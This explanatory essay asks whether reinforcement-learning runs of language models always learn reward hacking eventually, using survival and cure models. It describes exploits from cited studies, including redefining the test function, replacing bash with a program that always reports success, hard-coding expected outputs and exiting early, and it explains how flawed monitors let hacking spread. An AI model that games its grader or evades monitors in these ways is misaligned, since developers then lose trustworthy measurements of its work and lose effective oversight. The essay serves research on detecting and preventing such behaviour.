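# Would every training run eventually reward hack, or are some runs immune?

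## What it would mean for a run never to hack

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and a score determines which kinds of attempt become more common. If the score has a loophole, training can teach the model to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers who study this often repeat the same training several times, and the results can differ. Some runs end up exploiting the loophole on most problems, while others finish without exploiting it. One view is that the runs without hacking stopped too early, and all of them would have learned to hack given enough time. Another is that some of them never would, however long training continued. The disagreement matters in practice because long training is expensive, and people want to predict its results from short, cheap experiments.

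### How a run picks up an exploit

A training run is one execution of training, from the starting model to the last step. It begins with a working language model and a set of problems. At each step, the training program picks a few problems and samples several answers to each from the model. Each answer is called a rollout. The policy is the model at that moment, seen as a probability distribution over possible answers. A grader, usually another program, gives each rollout a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more probable, and the next step samples from the changed policy.

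In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, the update looks like this, in the notation of *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025):

θ ← θ + μ · E[ R(a) · ∇ log π(a, θ) ]

Here θ is the parameters, μ is the size of the adjustment, a is a rollout, R(a) is its reward, and π(a, θ) is the probability that the policy gives it. E is the average over rollouts that the policy produced, so reward can directly reinforce only what the policy samples.

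An exploit is a way to earn the reward without doing the intended task. *Steering RL Training*, a post from December 2025, describes an example from training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems. The grader checked each solution by calling a function, `run_tests()`, that held the real test cases. The prompt mentioned the function only by name. The grader ran the model's code in the same place as the tests, so a solution that contained its own `run_tests()` replaced the real one. Some replacements returned immediately without checking anything. Others printed values instead of comparing them, or tested for the solution's own wrong answers.

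Before training, the model used or attempted the exploit in 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four or five steps at 256 rollouts a step. After roughly 80 to 100 steps, every run without a countermeasure had learned the exploit, and the finished models hacked on about 79% of evaluation problems. Exploits don't have to involve code. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* includes a medical chat environment in which sycophancy earns the reward.

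An exploit this rare can take over because of how the update weights rollouts. This experiment and a later one in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) both used GRPO, which takes each rollout's reward, subtracts the average for all rollouts on the same problem, and divides by their standard deviation. *SimHack* gave a reward of 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the model's own. Suppose the policy samples sixteen answers to a hard problem, and fifteen compile but fail, earning 0.5 each, while one redefines `run_tests()` and earns 3.5. After normalisation the exploit has a weight of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so the update pushes the policy strongly towards the exploit. If all sixteen had compiled but failed, every weight would have been zero and the problem would have contributed nothing to the update.

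### Why runs of one recipe differ

A recipe is everything the experimenter fixes: the starting model, the problems and their order, the algorithm and its settings. Two runs of one recipe can still end differently, because each step depends on which rollouts the policy samples. *Steering RL Training* has small but clear examples. When the experimenters penalised rollouts that a 90%-accurate monitor flagged as hacks, one run in three still took up the exploit. When they used a language model as the monitor and discarded the rollouts it flagged, two in three did.

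A run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices, but which choices it fixes varies from study to study. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to locate things on a computer screen, the seed determines which 8,000 training prompts are used, their order and the sampling of rollouts, while the starting model is identical byte for byte. Deng and colleagues count the order of the problems as part of the recipe. By their definition, two *WinDOM* runs with different seeds would follow different recipes, so some of the variation that one study attributes to luck would count as the result of a design choice in another.

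Two training runs with the same seed can still differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the sum. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, but the result is 0.1 if the subtraction comes first. The number of requests a machine processes together changes the order of such additions, which occasionally changes a word of the output. In training, that word is part of a rollout, which affects the next policy.

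In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model admits that its answer to an arithmetic puzzle has failed, a behaviour that their reward did not score directly. Across 20 runs, the admission rate ranged from 0.26 to 0.90, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.34 and 0.49. With the seed fixed, splitting the same computation into chunks of different sizes produced admission rates from 0.19 to 0.85. They also restored one run's complete saved state at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the randomness of later rollouts. The continuations ended with admission rates from 0.11 to 0.88. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and the typical spread was considerably smaller.

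Findings about admitting failure may not transfer directly to hacking. An exploit earns reward itself, whereas an admission of failure is part of an answer that has failed, so training indirectly discourages the admission along with the rest of the answer. When Feng and colleagues shielded admissions from this effect in a pilot with three pairs of runs, disclosure rose by 0.19 on average, though larger follow-ups did not show that the shielding reliably made runs more alike. The branching experiment is still relevant to what an "immune" run could be. Unlike medical patients, who differ before treatment starts, runs of one recipe start from the same model. Whatever made one of them immune would therefore have to come from its own history of samples and rounding errors, perhaps quite late in that history.

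### Onset, horizon and survival

Here, "hacking" means that the model has learned to use an exploit regularly, so a stray hack among thousands of rollouts doesn't count. The onset is the training step at which hacking first passes a stated threshold, which varies between papers. Deng and colleagues use at least half of the rollouts in a step, while MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) use over 2% of episodes. *Steering RL Training* requires hacking rollouts to outnumber correct ones. A run that levels off with 30% of its rollouts hacking has an onset by the 2% rule but not by the 50% rule, so a count of "runs that never hacked" is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

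The horizon is the step at which the experimenter stops a run. A run that has not hacked by then is censored, meaning that its onset, if it has one, lies beyond the horizon. Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study closes. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) point out in *Survival Analysis Part I* that a censored time underestimates the true time to the event. Deng and colleagues score a censored run as though its onset were the last step. This is workable for comparing median onsets, but it gives the same number to a run that hacked at the last step and a run that might never have hacked.

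Survival analysis separates the two. It uses the survival curve, S(t), which is the fraction of runs that have not hacked by step t. The curve starts at 1 and never rises. When all runs share one horizon, the experimenter can estimate it by counting. When horizons differ, the usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which multiplies together the fractions of runs that got through each successive interval without hacking, so that every run contributes for as long as it was observed. Clark and colleagues add that the reason for stopping a run must carry no information about what would have happened next. A horizon set in advance meets this condition, but stopping a run because its reward has gone flat may well not.

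The hazard is the chance that a run which has not yet hacked starts to do so at the next step. Adding up the hazard to step t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t), and the two descriptions are interchangeable:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The equation is exact in continuous time and very close when the hazard per step is small. Clark and colleagues suggest reading H(t) as the number of events each individual would have had by time t if the event could repeat. A survival of 40% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.92.

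### The two views as formulas

If every run would eventually hack, then as t grows, S(t) falls to 0 or, equivalently, H(t) grows without limit. This can happen even if the hazard shrinks over time. If the hazard shrinks in proportion to 1/t, its total still grows without limit, though slowly, and every run eventually hacks. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/t², the total is finite and some runs never hack.

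Ordinary survival models take the first view for granted. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, describe the alternative, which dates from the 1940s and has since spread from cancer research to credit scoring and engineering reliability. A cure model allows a fraction of the population never to have the event. The most common version, the mixture cure model, is

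S(t) = (1 − p) + p · S_u(t)

where p is the fraction of susceptible runs, those that would hack eventually, and S_u(t) is the survival curve of those runs alone. S_u(t) falls from 1 to 0 like any ordinary survival curve. The remaining fraction, 1 − p, consists of immune runs and never moves. So the curve for all runs together falls from 1 to a floor at 1 − p, and H(t) levels off with it. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues add that the model describes proportions in a population and is a poor tool for classifying its members. A fitted value of p = 0.6 would not identify which of the surviving runs are immune.

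In an invented example, ten runs of one recipe each have a horizon of 200 steps. Six hack, starting at steps 70, 85, 90, 95, 110 and 120. The other four reach step 200 without hacking, so they are censored. The survival curve drops by 10 percentage points at each onset and stays at 40% from step 120 to the horizon.

Both models can put S(200) at 40%. In the cure model, set p = 0.6 and let all the susceptible runs have hacked by step 120. On the other side, take the simplest model in which every run hacks, a constant hazard, and choose its size so that 40% survive 200 steps; that comes to about 0.46% per step. Each further block of 200 steps then leaves 40% of whatever was left before. Now extend both to ten times the horizon:

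| Step | Not yet hacked: cure model | Not yet hacked: constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 40% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 0.01% |

The last figure is 0.4^10. The gap is even larger for the four censored runs, which each have no chance of hacking by step 2,000 under the cure model but a 99.97% chance under the constant hazard.

A constant hazard describes these ten runs only crudely, since it predicts two or three onsets before step 70 and the example has none. The first view doesn't require a constant hazard. It is also compatible with a frailty model, in which hazards differ from run to run but none is zero, and the results of that model would fall somewhere between the two columns.

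### Three meanings of "never"

People who say that a run never hacks may mean that it did not hack before it ended, which is all that most experiments can report. The longest pilot runs in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) lasted 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the experiment they reproduce, and the paper acknowledges that hacking might return with longer training. It also warns that a model which has learned very little has had no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking can reflect weak training. This first meaning is enough for someone comparing two countermeasures on a fixed budget, or for someone who will stop the real run at the same step as the test runs.

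A developer about to start a much longer run needs the stronger claim that the recipe will not lead to hacking within any horizon anyone will train for. This allows a nonzero hazard, as long as its sum over the longest plausible run is negligible. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* argues that a run is very unlikely to produce a hacking model if the probability of a hack in each rollout is many orders of magnitude smaller than one divided by the total number of completions. The post also notes that such small probabilities are hard to estimate because many different strings of text amount to a hack. The inference also requires the probability to stay tiny as training changes the policy.

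Clinical statisticians often accept this second meaning too. Nobody is immune to death, so when the event under study includes death, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues interpret the "cured" fraction as the people whose hazard becomes negligible after long enough follow-up.

Taken literally, though, the cure formula implies that an immune run would never hack, however long it continued. *A parametric mixture cure rate model with competing risks* (2026) describes the convention that immune individuals have infinite survival times. This meaning matters to a theorist who wants to know where a learning algorithm ends up. It also matters to anyone who extrapolates from a fitted curve, because the result can depend mostly on the assumption about the limit, as it does in the table.

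The answers can differ. If a recipe's hazard settles at one in a billion per step, every run of it hacks given unlimited time, so the first view is correct about it. But a run of a million steps has about a 0.1% chance of hacking, and a developer deciding whether to start that run could reasonably treat it as immune.

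## The case that every run would eventually hack

The argument that every run would eventually hack starts from the fact that the policy is trained on its own samples. If an exploit has any probability at all, the policy will sample it sooner or later. When the exploit earns more than the other rollouts for the same problem, the update makes it more probable, so it appears more often and is reinforced again. If this argument is right, an exploit that starts out rare will take longer to become common, but it will still become common.

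If the exploit has probability p in each rollout and a step samples N rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once in that step is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to pN when the exploit is rare. At 128 rollouts a step, an exploit with a probability of one in a thousand appears about every 8 steps, one in a million about every 7,800 steps, and one in a billion about every 7.8 million. If p stays constant and some fixed, nonzero share of appearances start a takeoff, each step adds the same amount to the cumulative hazard, so H(t) grows without limit and S(t) approaches 0.

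Both premises can fail. Training might lower p before the policy finds the exploit, and the exploit might not earn more reward than the policy's current behaviour. Convergence theorems for policy gradients make the argument precise for idealised learners, but for real language models the evidence is mostly experimental.

### A hidden reward for one word

The most direct evidence comes from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, to write short pieces of prose, and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The reward was

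combined = (1 − w) · visible + w · hidden

where "visible" is the score on the task in the prompt, "hidden" is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight of the hidden part. The prompt never mentioned the word. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch of 128. The design is artificial, but it leaves no room for argument about whether a given rollout is a hack.

To test rarity, Prime Intellect asked for a story about an ancient forest, with no other constraints. It ran the experiment separately for six words, only some of which belong naturally in such a story.

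| Hidden word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

The "Tuesday" run was at 47.7% at step 100 and still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that a hack's baseline frequency affects how fast it spreads, but not whether it can.

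Above a baseline of about 1%, each doubling of the baseline saves three to five steps. Steady exponential growth would produce this pattern, because a word that starts out half as common needs only one extra doubling to catch up. Prime Intellect reports that the relationship flattens below 1%, which it attributes to an early "search" phase that takes most of the time when the word is rare.

"Flattens" fairly describes "ocean" and "copper", which took almost exactly the same time, but not "Tuesday". Extending the rule of three to five steps per doubling down from "midnight" would put "copper" at 25 to 30 steps and "Tuesday" at 28 to 35, but they took 45 and more than 100. The delay at the bottom of the table grows faster than the rule predicts, as one would expect if the run spends most of its time waiting for the first few examples. The rule therefore fails in the part of the table that matters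 most for rare exploits.

Prime Intellect gives three conditions for a model to learn a hack. The hidden reward must vary between the rollouts in a batch, since otherwise it doesn't favor any rollout over another. The model must have a nonzero probability of producing the hack before training. And the gradient from the visible task must not dominate the combined gradient.

Hacking starts slowly because learning depends on variation in the hidden reward, which is small when the hack is rare. If the reward is 1 when a story contains a certain word and 0 when it doesn't, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of stories with the word. That is about 0.0016 when the word is in 0.16% of stories and 0.25 when it is in half of them. In runs that rewarded the word "silver", the word went from nearly absent to about half of responses in roughly 20 steps, and the variance peaked within two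 steps of takeoff. This peak is weaker evidence for the mechanism than Prime Intellect takes it to be, because p(1 − p) is always largest when p is one half, whatever caused the rise.

### Competition from the real task

Only the condition about the visible task allows for runs that don't hack. Prime Intellect explored this condition by keeping the prompt and the hidden reward fixed and changing how the visible score worked. The prompts now included checkable constraints. One asked for exactly five sentences on the benefits of exercise, all in lower case, without commas, and each starting with a different letter, among other requirements. The hidden word was "silver".

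| Rule for the visible score | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

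Hacking came soonest when the visible task was impossible, and latest when it was moderately hard and the model could keep improving at it. Prime Intellect attributes this to competing gradients. Each rollout provides very little information, roughly whether it was better or worse than its group, and the different parts of the reward share that signal. While the model can still improve at the visible task, most of the signal is about that task. When the visible score is already perfect or the model has no hope of raising it, all of the signal is about the hidden reward.

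The budget is a metaphor, but GRPO's normalisation suggests one concrete way it could work. Suppose w is 0.2 and one of sixteen responses contains "silver". If all sixteen have the same visible score, the hidden bonus gives the "silver" response a weight of about +3.9, as for the lone exploit in the earlier coding example. If the visible scores instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same bonus is smaller than that variation, and a "silver" response with an average visible score gets a weight of only about +0.9. If including the word lowers the response's visible score by 0.25, the advantage disappears.

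An odd result from Prime Intellect fits this account. Adding a rule that no word in the response could contain the letter "v" encouraged the hack, even though "silver" contains one. So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible score could no longer rise very far, and once it levelled off, only the hidden reward was left to improve. Deng and colleagues found something similar in coding runs. Putting the easy problems first led to hacking sooner than many other orderings did, possibly because the hard problems then come late in training, where correct solutions are too rare to compete with the exploit.

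All five scoring rules in the table led to hacking. Competition delayed it from 38 steps to 77 but didn't prevent it. Someone who believes every run would hack could also argue that competition is always temporary, because a model eventually nearly stops improving at the real task.

That argument depends heavily on how Prime Intellect built the reward. "Silver" always earns a bonus on top of the visible score, so it increases the reward even when the response is otherwise perfect. Many real exploits instead replace doing the task. Deng and colleagues used a reward that gives a correct program and a successful hack the same amount. A policy that solved every problem honestly would gain nothing by hacking, so the update would not favour the exploit. Honest solutions could compete with the exploit in this way for as long as the training problems stay within the model's ability.

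### How rare the rarest word was

The claim that there is no rarity floor depends on the word "Tuesday", but that run is censored, meaning it ended before reaching Prime Intellect's own threshold for hacking. This matters less than it might, because the share was at 47.7% when the run ended, long past the 2% threshold that MacDiarmid and colleagues use, and would very probably have kept rising. Still, the last row of the table gives only a lower bound on the delay, while the other rows give measurements, so readers can't use it to work out how the delay grows as words get rarer.

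A more serious problem is that 0.16% isn't very rare. With a batch of 128, a word at that initial frequency would appear about once every five steps, or about 20 times in 100 steps, even if training didn't make it more common. The `run_tests()` exploit in *Steering RL Training* started at nearly the same rate per step. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would have about a 1.3% chance of appearing at least once in a run of this length. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training amplifies exploits that turn up every few steps, but it didn't test exploits that turn up every few thousand steps.

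The baselines are also uncertain for the rarest words. All six baselines are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect counted words in 640 stories and that "Tuesday" appeared in one of them. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The ranges for "copper", which appeared twice, and "ocean", which appeared three times, overlap with it almost completely, so the order of the three rarest words is uncertain. The words also differ in how easily they fit the stories. A copper key fits easily into a forest story, but stories about "Tuesday" had to become a different kind of story, with more iron and rivers and fewer crystals and lanterns. That may have slowed the run regardless of how rare the word was at the start.

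Prime Intellect gives one figure for each condition and mentions neither seeds nor repeated runs, so small differences in the tables, such as 47 steps against 51, are hard to interpret. More importantly, a single run per recipe can't show whether some runs of that recipe would have failed to hack. If nine out of ten runs of a recipe hacked, the table would most likely look the same. Repeating the experiment would be inexpensive, because Prime Intellect says that demonstrating the effect costs $0.64 and takes half an hour.

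Prime Intellect tried several system prompts on the 1B and 3B versions of Llama, and one run finished without hacking. With no system prompt, hacking took off at step 64 in the 1B model and step 66 in the 3B model. With a prompt telling the model not to write about metals, it took off sooner, at steps 41 and 53, perhaps because the prompt primed the model to use words like "silver". With a prompt saying that the model could optimise for any scoring patterns, hacking took off at step 51 in the 1B model, but the 3B model had not hacked by step 100. Someone who thinks every run hacks would say this one needed more steps, but because it was a single run and wasn't continued, it could equally well have been immune.

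Hacking more often before training doesn't always lead to earlier onset. In 325 coding runs across 33 recipes, Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher baseline rate of hacking could take considerably longer to reach the 50% threshold. This makes onset harder to predict from a baseline, but it doesn't contradict the idea that rare exploits eventually take over. Results from one of their two environments support that idea. The prompt there showed some example tests, and the grader accepted any program that passed them. At first, incorrect programs that passed by luck were relatively common, and programs that blatantly hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually took over.

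### Larger models and working exploits

Two far larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, provide more realistic evidence than a planted word in a 1B model. Both learned to hack reliably in a varied set of exploitable coding environments, although the experimenters had told them nothing about the hacks. A curriculum helped with exploration, but both models found their first exploits fairly easily. They went on to overwrite tests, read out the expected answers and exit early with a code that signals success. In one environment, the experimenters included many tests that a model could neither overwrite nor special-case, expecting that it would have to reason its way around them. GPT-OSS bypassed the tests by replacing the `bash` program with a dummy that always reports success.

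The `bash` trick shows why the argument from sampling may be stronger for realistic environments than for a hidden word. The argument depends on the total probability of all available exploits, including those nobody has thought of. Closing the obvious ones lowers the total without bringing it to zero. When the experimenters added a prompt partway through training that forbade hacking in the strongest terms, the hack rate dropped but soon recovered. The results for Kimi were less consistent. It started with a lower tendency to hack, its training was harder to tune, and it never found a hack in one environment, SWE-Fixer.

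The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has run a more systematic set of experiments. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on competitive programming problems with three working exploits, one of which was to end the program before the tests could run. They gave the models information about the exploits in different ways:

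| How the models learned about the exploits | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt described them and asked the model not to use them | 4 models at 3 penalty settings | All four models hacked at most settings |
| Fine-tuning on about 70,000 synthetic documents | 4 models, 2 seeds each | All 4 Olmo runs hacked; none of the 4 GPT-OSS runs did |
| Both | 4 models, 2 seeds each | All models hacked |

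The penalty is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model. Another test used only Olmo 7B, with six prompts that ranged from asking it to hack to asking it not to. All six runs hacked. The run prompted to hack did so first and the one prompted not to did so last, which is roughly what we would expect if factors like the prompt only change how long hacking takes to appear.

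The four GPT-OSS runs that failed to hack are weak evidence that these models are immune in general. After fine-tuning on documents and before reinforcement learning, models without hints hacked at an extremely low but nonzero rate, so the exploit was available in principle. GPT-OSS models learned to use the exploits when the prompt described them, and GPT-OSS 120b found plenty of exploits in the other project without any description. The four runs look more like runs with a very small p, which is what the argument from sampling predicts for slow cases, but nobody continued them to find out.

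The two seeds of each recipe also always gave the same result. In these experiments, whether a run hacked depended on the model and on what it had been able to learn about the exploits. But two seeds are too few to rule out that chance also matters, with some runs of a recipe hacking and others not. If half the runs of a recipe were immune, two of them would still match half the time.

Golechha and colleagues also saw hacking disappear and return. In several long runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and with further training it learned to hack again, more robustly. They can't explain this and suspect it could simply be a training defect. Anyone who looked at the model only during the collapse would have concluded that it didn't hack.

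*Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on synthetic data, then trained them with reinforcement learning in an exploitable environment and measured hacking on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. The hacking rate rose from 4% before fine-tuning to 41% after reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B would have looked clean after fine-tuning, when its rate was only 3%, but reinforcement learning raised it to 17%.

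Results like these probably overstate how reliably hacking appears, because people who want to study hacking keep adjusting their setup until they get some. Golechha and colleagues got consistent hacking only after changing their training code and data, including a switch to problems so hard that a strong commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved about 5% of them. For the models fine-tuned on documents, they also had to increase exploration, partly by sampling more rollouts per problem. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that direct reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8B and 14B versions, failed to produce hacking. The high success rates therefore come from setups that, unlike a developer's ordinary one, were adjusted until they produced hacking.

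### Discoveries that came late

If many runs without hacking are merely unfinished, there should be cases where a behaviour appeared after a long absence, and there are quite a few. The shortest is in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), where a model could rewrite the `run_tests()` function that graded its code. For about the first 10 steps, the model often tried to do this, but mostly wrote tests that its own solutions failed. From about step 10 to step 25, it went back to trying to solve the problems. When that earned little reward, it returned to rewriting the tests, this time with a different method that worked. An observer who stopped at step 20 would have reported that the model had tried hacking and given it up.

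In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) report a wider range of delays before hacking began. They trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as the judge, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a friendly closing phrase or praise for itself. They tested four features on two datasets, one feature per run, for a total of eight runs. Six runs hacked, starting at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. If they had stopped every run at step 250, they would have counted five runs without hacking instead of two.

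In the two slowest runs, the feature was self-praise. Early in training, the odds of finding it in a successful response were only about half the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so ordinary progress on the task pushed the model away from it. A larger bonus led to earlier hacking. In one setting, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to 91 to 70. These results are consistent with the idea that the time a hack takes depends on the size of the reward and its overlap with good work. Wang and colleagues explain the two runs that never hacked in the same way. They suggest that the features were too rare in those datasets, and that the model would probably need far more training to find them. If so, those runs would eventually hack too, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

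Researchers have deliberately looked for late discoveries outside reward hacking. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so that its earlier training data couldn't contain solutions. On their main family of puzzles, the model produced no full solution in 128 attempts at each problem. Rewarding only full solutions didn't work because every rollout got 0. They then gave partial credit for each test passed, which helped for about 100 steps. When progress stalled, they switched back to rewarding only full solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly 450 steps, then jumped to almost 100%. Someone who had stopped at step 400 would have concluded that the model couldn't learn these puzzles. On a different task, simulating bouncing balls, a similar jump came at around step 200.

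Learning may have continued during the long wait. Each step sampled 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.5% would have meant about four rewarded solutions a step. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) includes a theorem in which training on a mix of easy and hard versions of a task produces the same pattern, a long plateau with almost no reward followed by a rapid rise. Updates from the easy versions keep improving skills that the hard ones need, even after reward on the easy ones has stopped increasing. If exploits work like this, a run's hazard could be rising during a plateau that looks flat.

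But Sun and colleagues also found plateaus that didn't end. Without the period of partial credit, the model stayed stuck. On a harder family of puzzles, it stayed at zero even with partial credit. When they prepared the model with other puzzles instead, practice on pattern matching led to near-complete mastery of the main family, while practice on similarly difficult puzzles that involved reading colours as numbers left it stuck at a low success rate. So whether a run can reach a reward can depend on what the model has already learned, and more training steps don't make up for missing that preparation.

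*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, describes a starker example, a run whose reward was exactly 0 for all 156 of its steps. Every rollout failed, so the gradient was zero. The book concludes that the setup could not learn the task even in principle, but 156 steps of failure aren't enough to tell an impossible task from one where success is very unlikely. They do show that the feedback that drives amplification can't start until a rollout succeeds.

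Very long runs give mixed evidence on whether a plateau is permanent. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), researchers restarted training from what looked like a plateau and continued for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. Accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. ProRL, a method for prolonged training of reasoning models, reached a plateau after 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (2025) compares two ways of continuing from there. More steps of the same training led to stagnation and then decline, while sampling more rollouts for each prompt led to steady improvement in mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The plateau was therefore a limit of the training recipe rather than the model. For hacking, this would mean that a run can be permanently stuck under one recipe and still hack under another with more rollouts. Deng and colleagues also found that sampling more rollouts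 can make hacking start earlier.

The best-known late discovery is older than any of these. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and some 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. The researchers believed this would be the last new strategy. At 380 million games, the seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and "surfing" it to the shelter, because a quirk in the simulation let agents push themselves along while holding the box they stood on. If training had stopped at 300 million games, nearly three times as long as the hiders had needed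 to learn to lock the ramps, the seekers would not have found the exploit.

In hide-and-seek, each team's progress changed the problem for the other, which created a pressure to find new strategies that a fixed grader doesn't. The seekers, for example, had little use for surfing until the hiders started locking up the ramps. Even there, the later strategies depended on the training settings. Baker and colleagues used a batch size of 64,000 and got similar results at 32,000, but runs at 16,000 and 8,000 never converged. When they varied the environment less from game to game, fewer of the strategies appeared.

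## The case that some runs never hack

People who think some runs are immune point out that when an experiment is repeated, the runs often end up either hacking heavily or hardly at all, with few in between. The proposed explanation is that training strengthens whatever earns reward first. A policy that learns early to solve its problems honestly is rewarded for honest solutions, so it produces more of them and has less reward left to gain from an exploit.

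In the earlier coding example, one exploit among fifteen failures had a weight of about +3.9. If seven of the other fifteen rollouts are instead correct programs, which receive the same reward as a hack, the exploit's weight drops to +1.0. Each correct program has the same weight, so their combined weight is seven times the exploit's. If all fifteen are correct, every weight is zero. A policy this reliable on every problem could therefore sample the exploit any number of times without the update reinforcing it.

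### Why cancer researchers needed cure models

Cancer doctors commonly reported the percentage of patients who survived five years, but that figure includes both people whose cancer will never return and people who will die of it in the sixth year. *Minimum Follow-up Time Required for the Estimation of Statistical Cure* (2005) therefore estimates how many years a study must follow patients before it can estimate the fraction who are cured.

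The first cure model came from Boag, who in 1949 collected records from several English cancer centres. The survival times of patients who died of the disease followed a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. Boag reasoned that if a large group remained alive and free of symptoms ten years later, well outside that curve, then "a proportion of the patients was permanently cured by the treatment". In *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024) reanalyse Boag's data on 121 women with breast cancer and estimate that 30% were cured, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 48%. They list a 1952 paper by Berkson and Gage among the first to extend the idea.

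In Boag's data, the survival curve is almost flat after 90 months, except for one death at 120.6 months. If observation had ended at ten years, the study would have missed that death by less than three weeks. Maller and colleagues call a plateau suggestive rather than definitive evidence of cure, because a sample can produce one by chance.

Cancer researchers also had a physical reason to believe that cure was possible, because a treatment can remove or kill every cancer cell. Anyone who proposes a cure model for training runs needs a similar reason to believe that some runs never hack.

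### Where immunity could come from

A run may be immune because of its starting model or the rest of its recipe. The model might be too weak to write a working exploit, or the grader might never reward the exploit more than what the policy already does. Every run of the recipe shares this immunity, so the survival curve stays at 100%. This can't explain why six out of ten runs of the same recipe hack and four don't.

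Random sampling early in a run could explain that. Two runs could start from the same policy, but one might happen to sample several successful exploits while it is still bad at the task, and the other might sample correct solutions to the same problems. Each update makes the next samples more like the rewarded ones, so a small difference between the runs can grow.

A run could also become immune later in training, through lock-in. A run that could easily have learned the exploit at step 100 may sample only honest solutions by step 1,000. The share of immune runs would then depend on how often lock-in happens before hacking.

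Runs of the same recipe can differ permanently only through early chance and later lock-in. A difference between recipes is easy to mistake for such a difference between runs, because many experimenters let the seed change the order of the training problems, which is part of the recipe. Deng and colleagues chose four orderings with the help of a simulator, and these delayed hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones. If an order kept a run from hacking, a developer could reuse it, whereas a lucky sequence of rollouts is much harder to reproduce.

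### All-or-nothing outcomes

The split between runs that hack and runs that don't is clearest in *Steering RL Training*. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained each run for 200 steps, with three seeds per condition. Every run without an intervention hacked. With an intervention, most runs either stayed clean or began hacking and reached 40–60% of problems. Hacking rose above 20% in four runs where a monitor discarded suspicious rollouts and in one where a monitor penalised them. A 2026 workshop paper on the same environment, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, lists variability across training runs among the challenges for such methods.

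One of three runs adopted the exploit despite penalties from a 90%-accurate monitor, and it shows how early luck might work. The monitor's errors were random, and around step 50 it happened to miss a few hacks. The average reward for hacking briefly rose above the average for all rollouts. By about step 100, roughly 20% of rollouts were hacks.

The timing matters because honest attempts earn more reward on average as the policy improves. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a larger study by the same researchers, puts the expected reward under this monitor at 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt when the policy solves 35% of its problems. By the same arithmetic, an honest attempt earns only 0.8 when the policy solves 20%, roughly where training starts. So a policy that samples a few lucky hacks early would lose little by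 switching to hacking, while one that has already improved at the task would lose reward on average.

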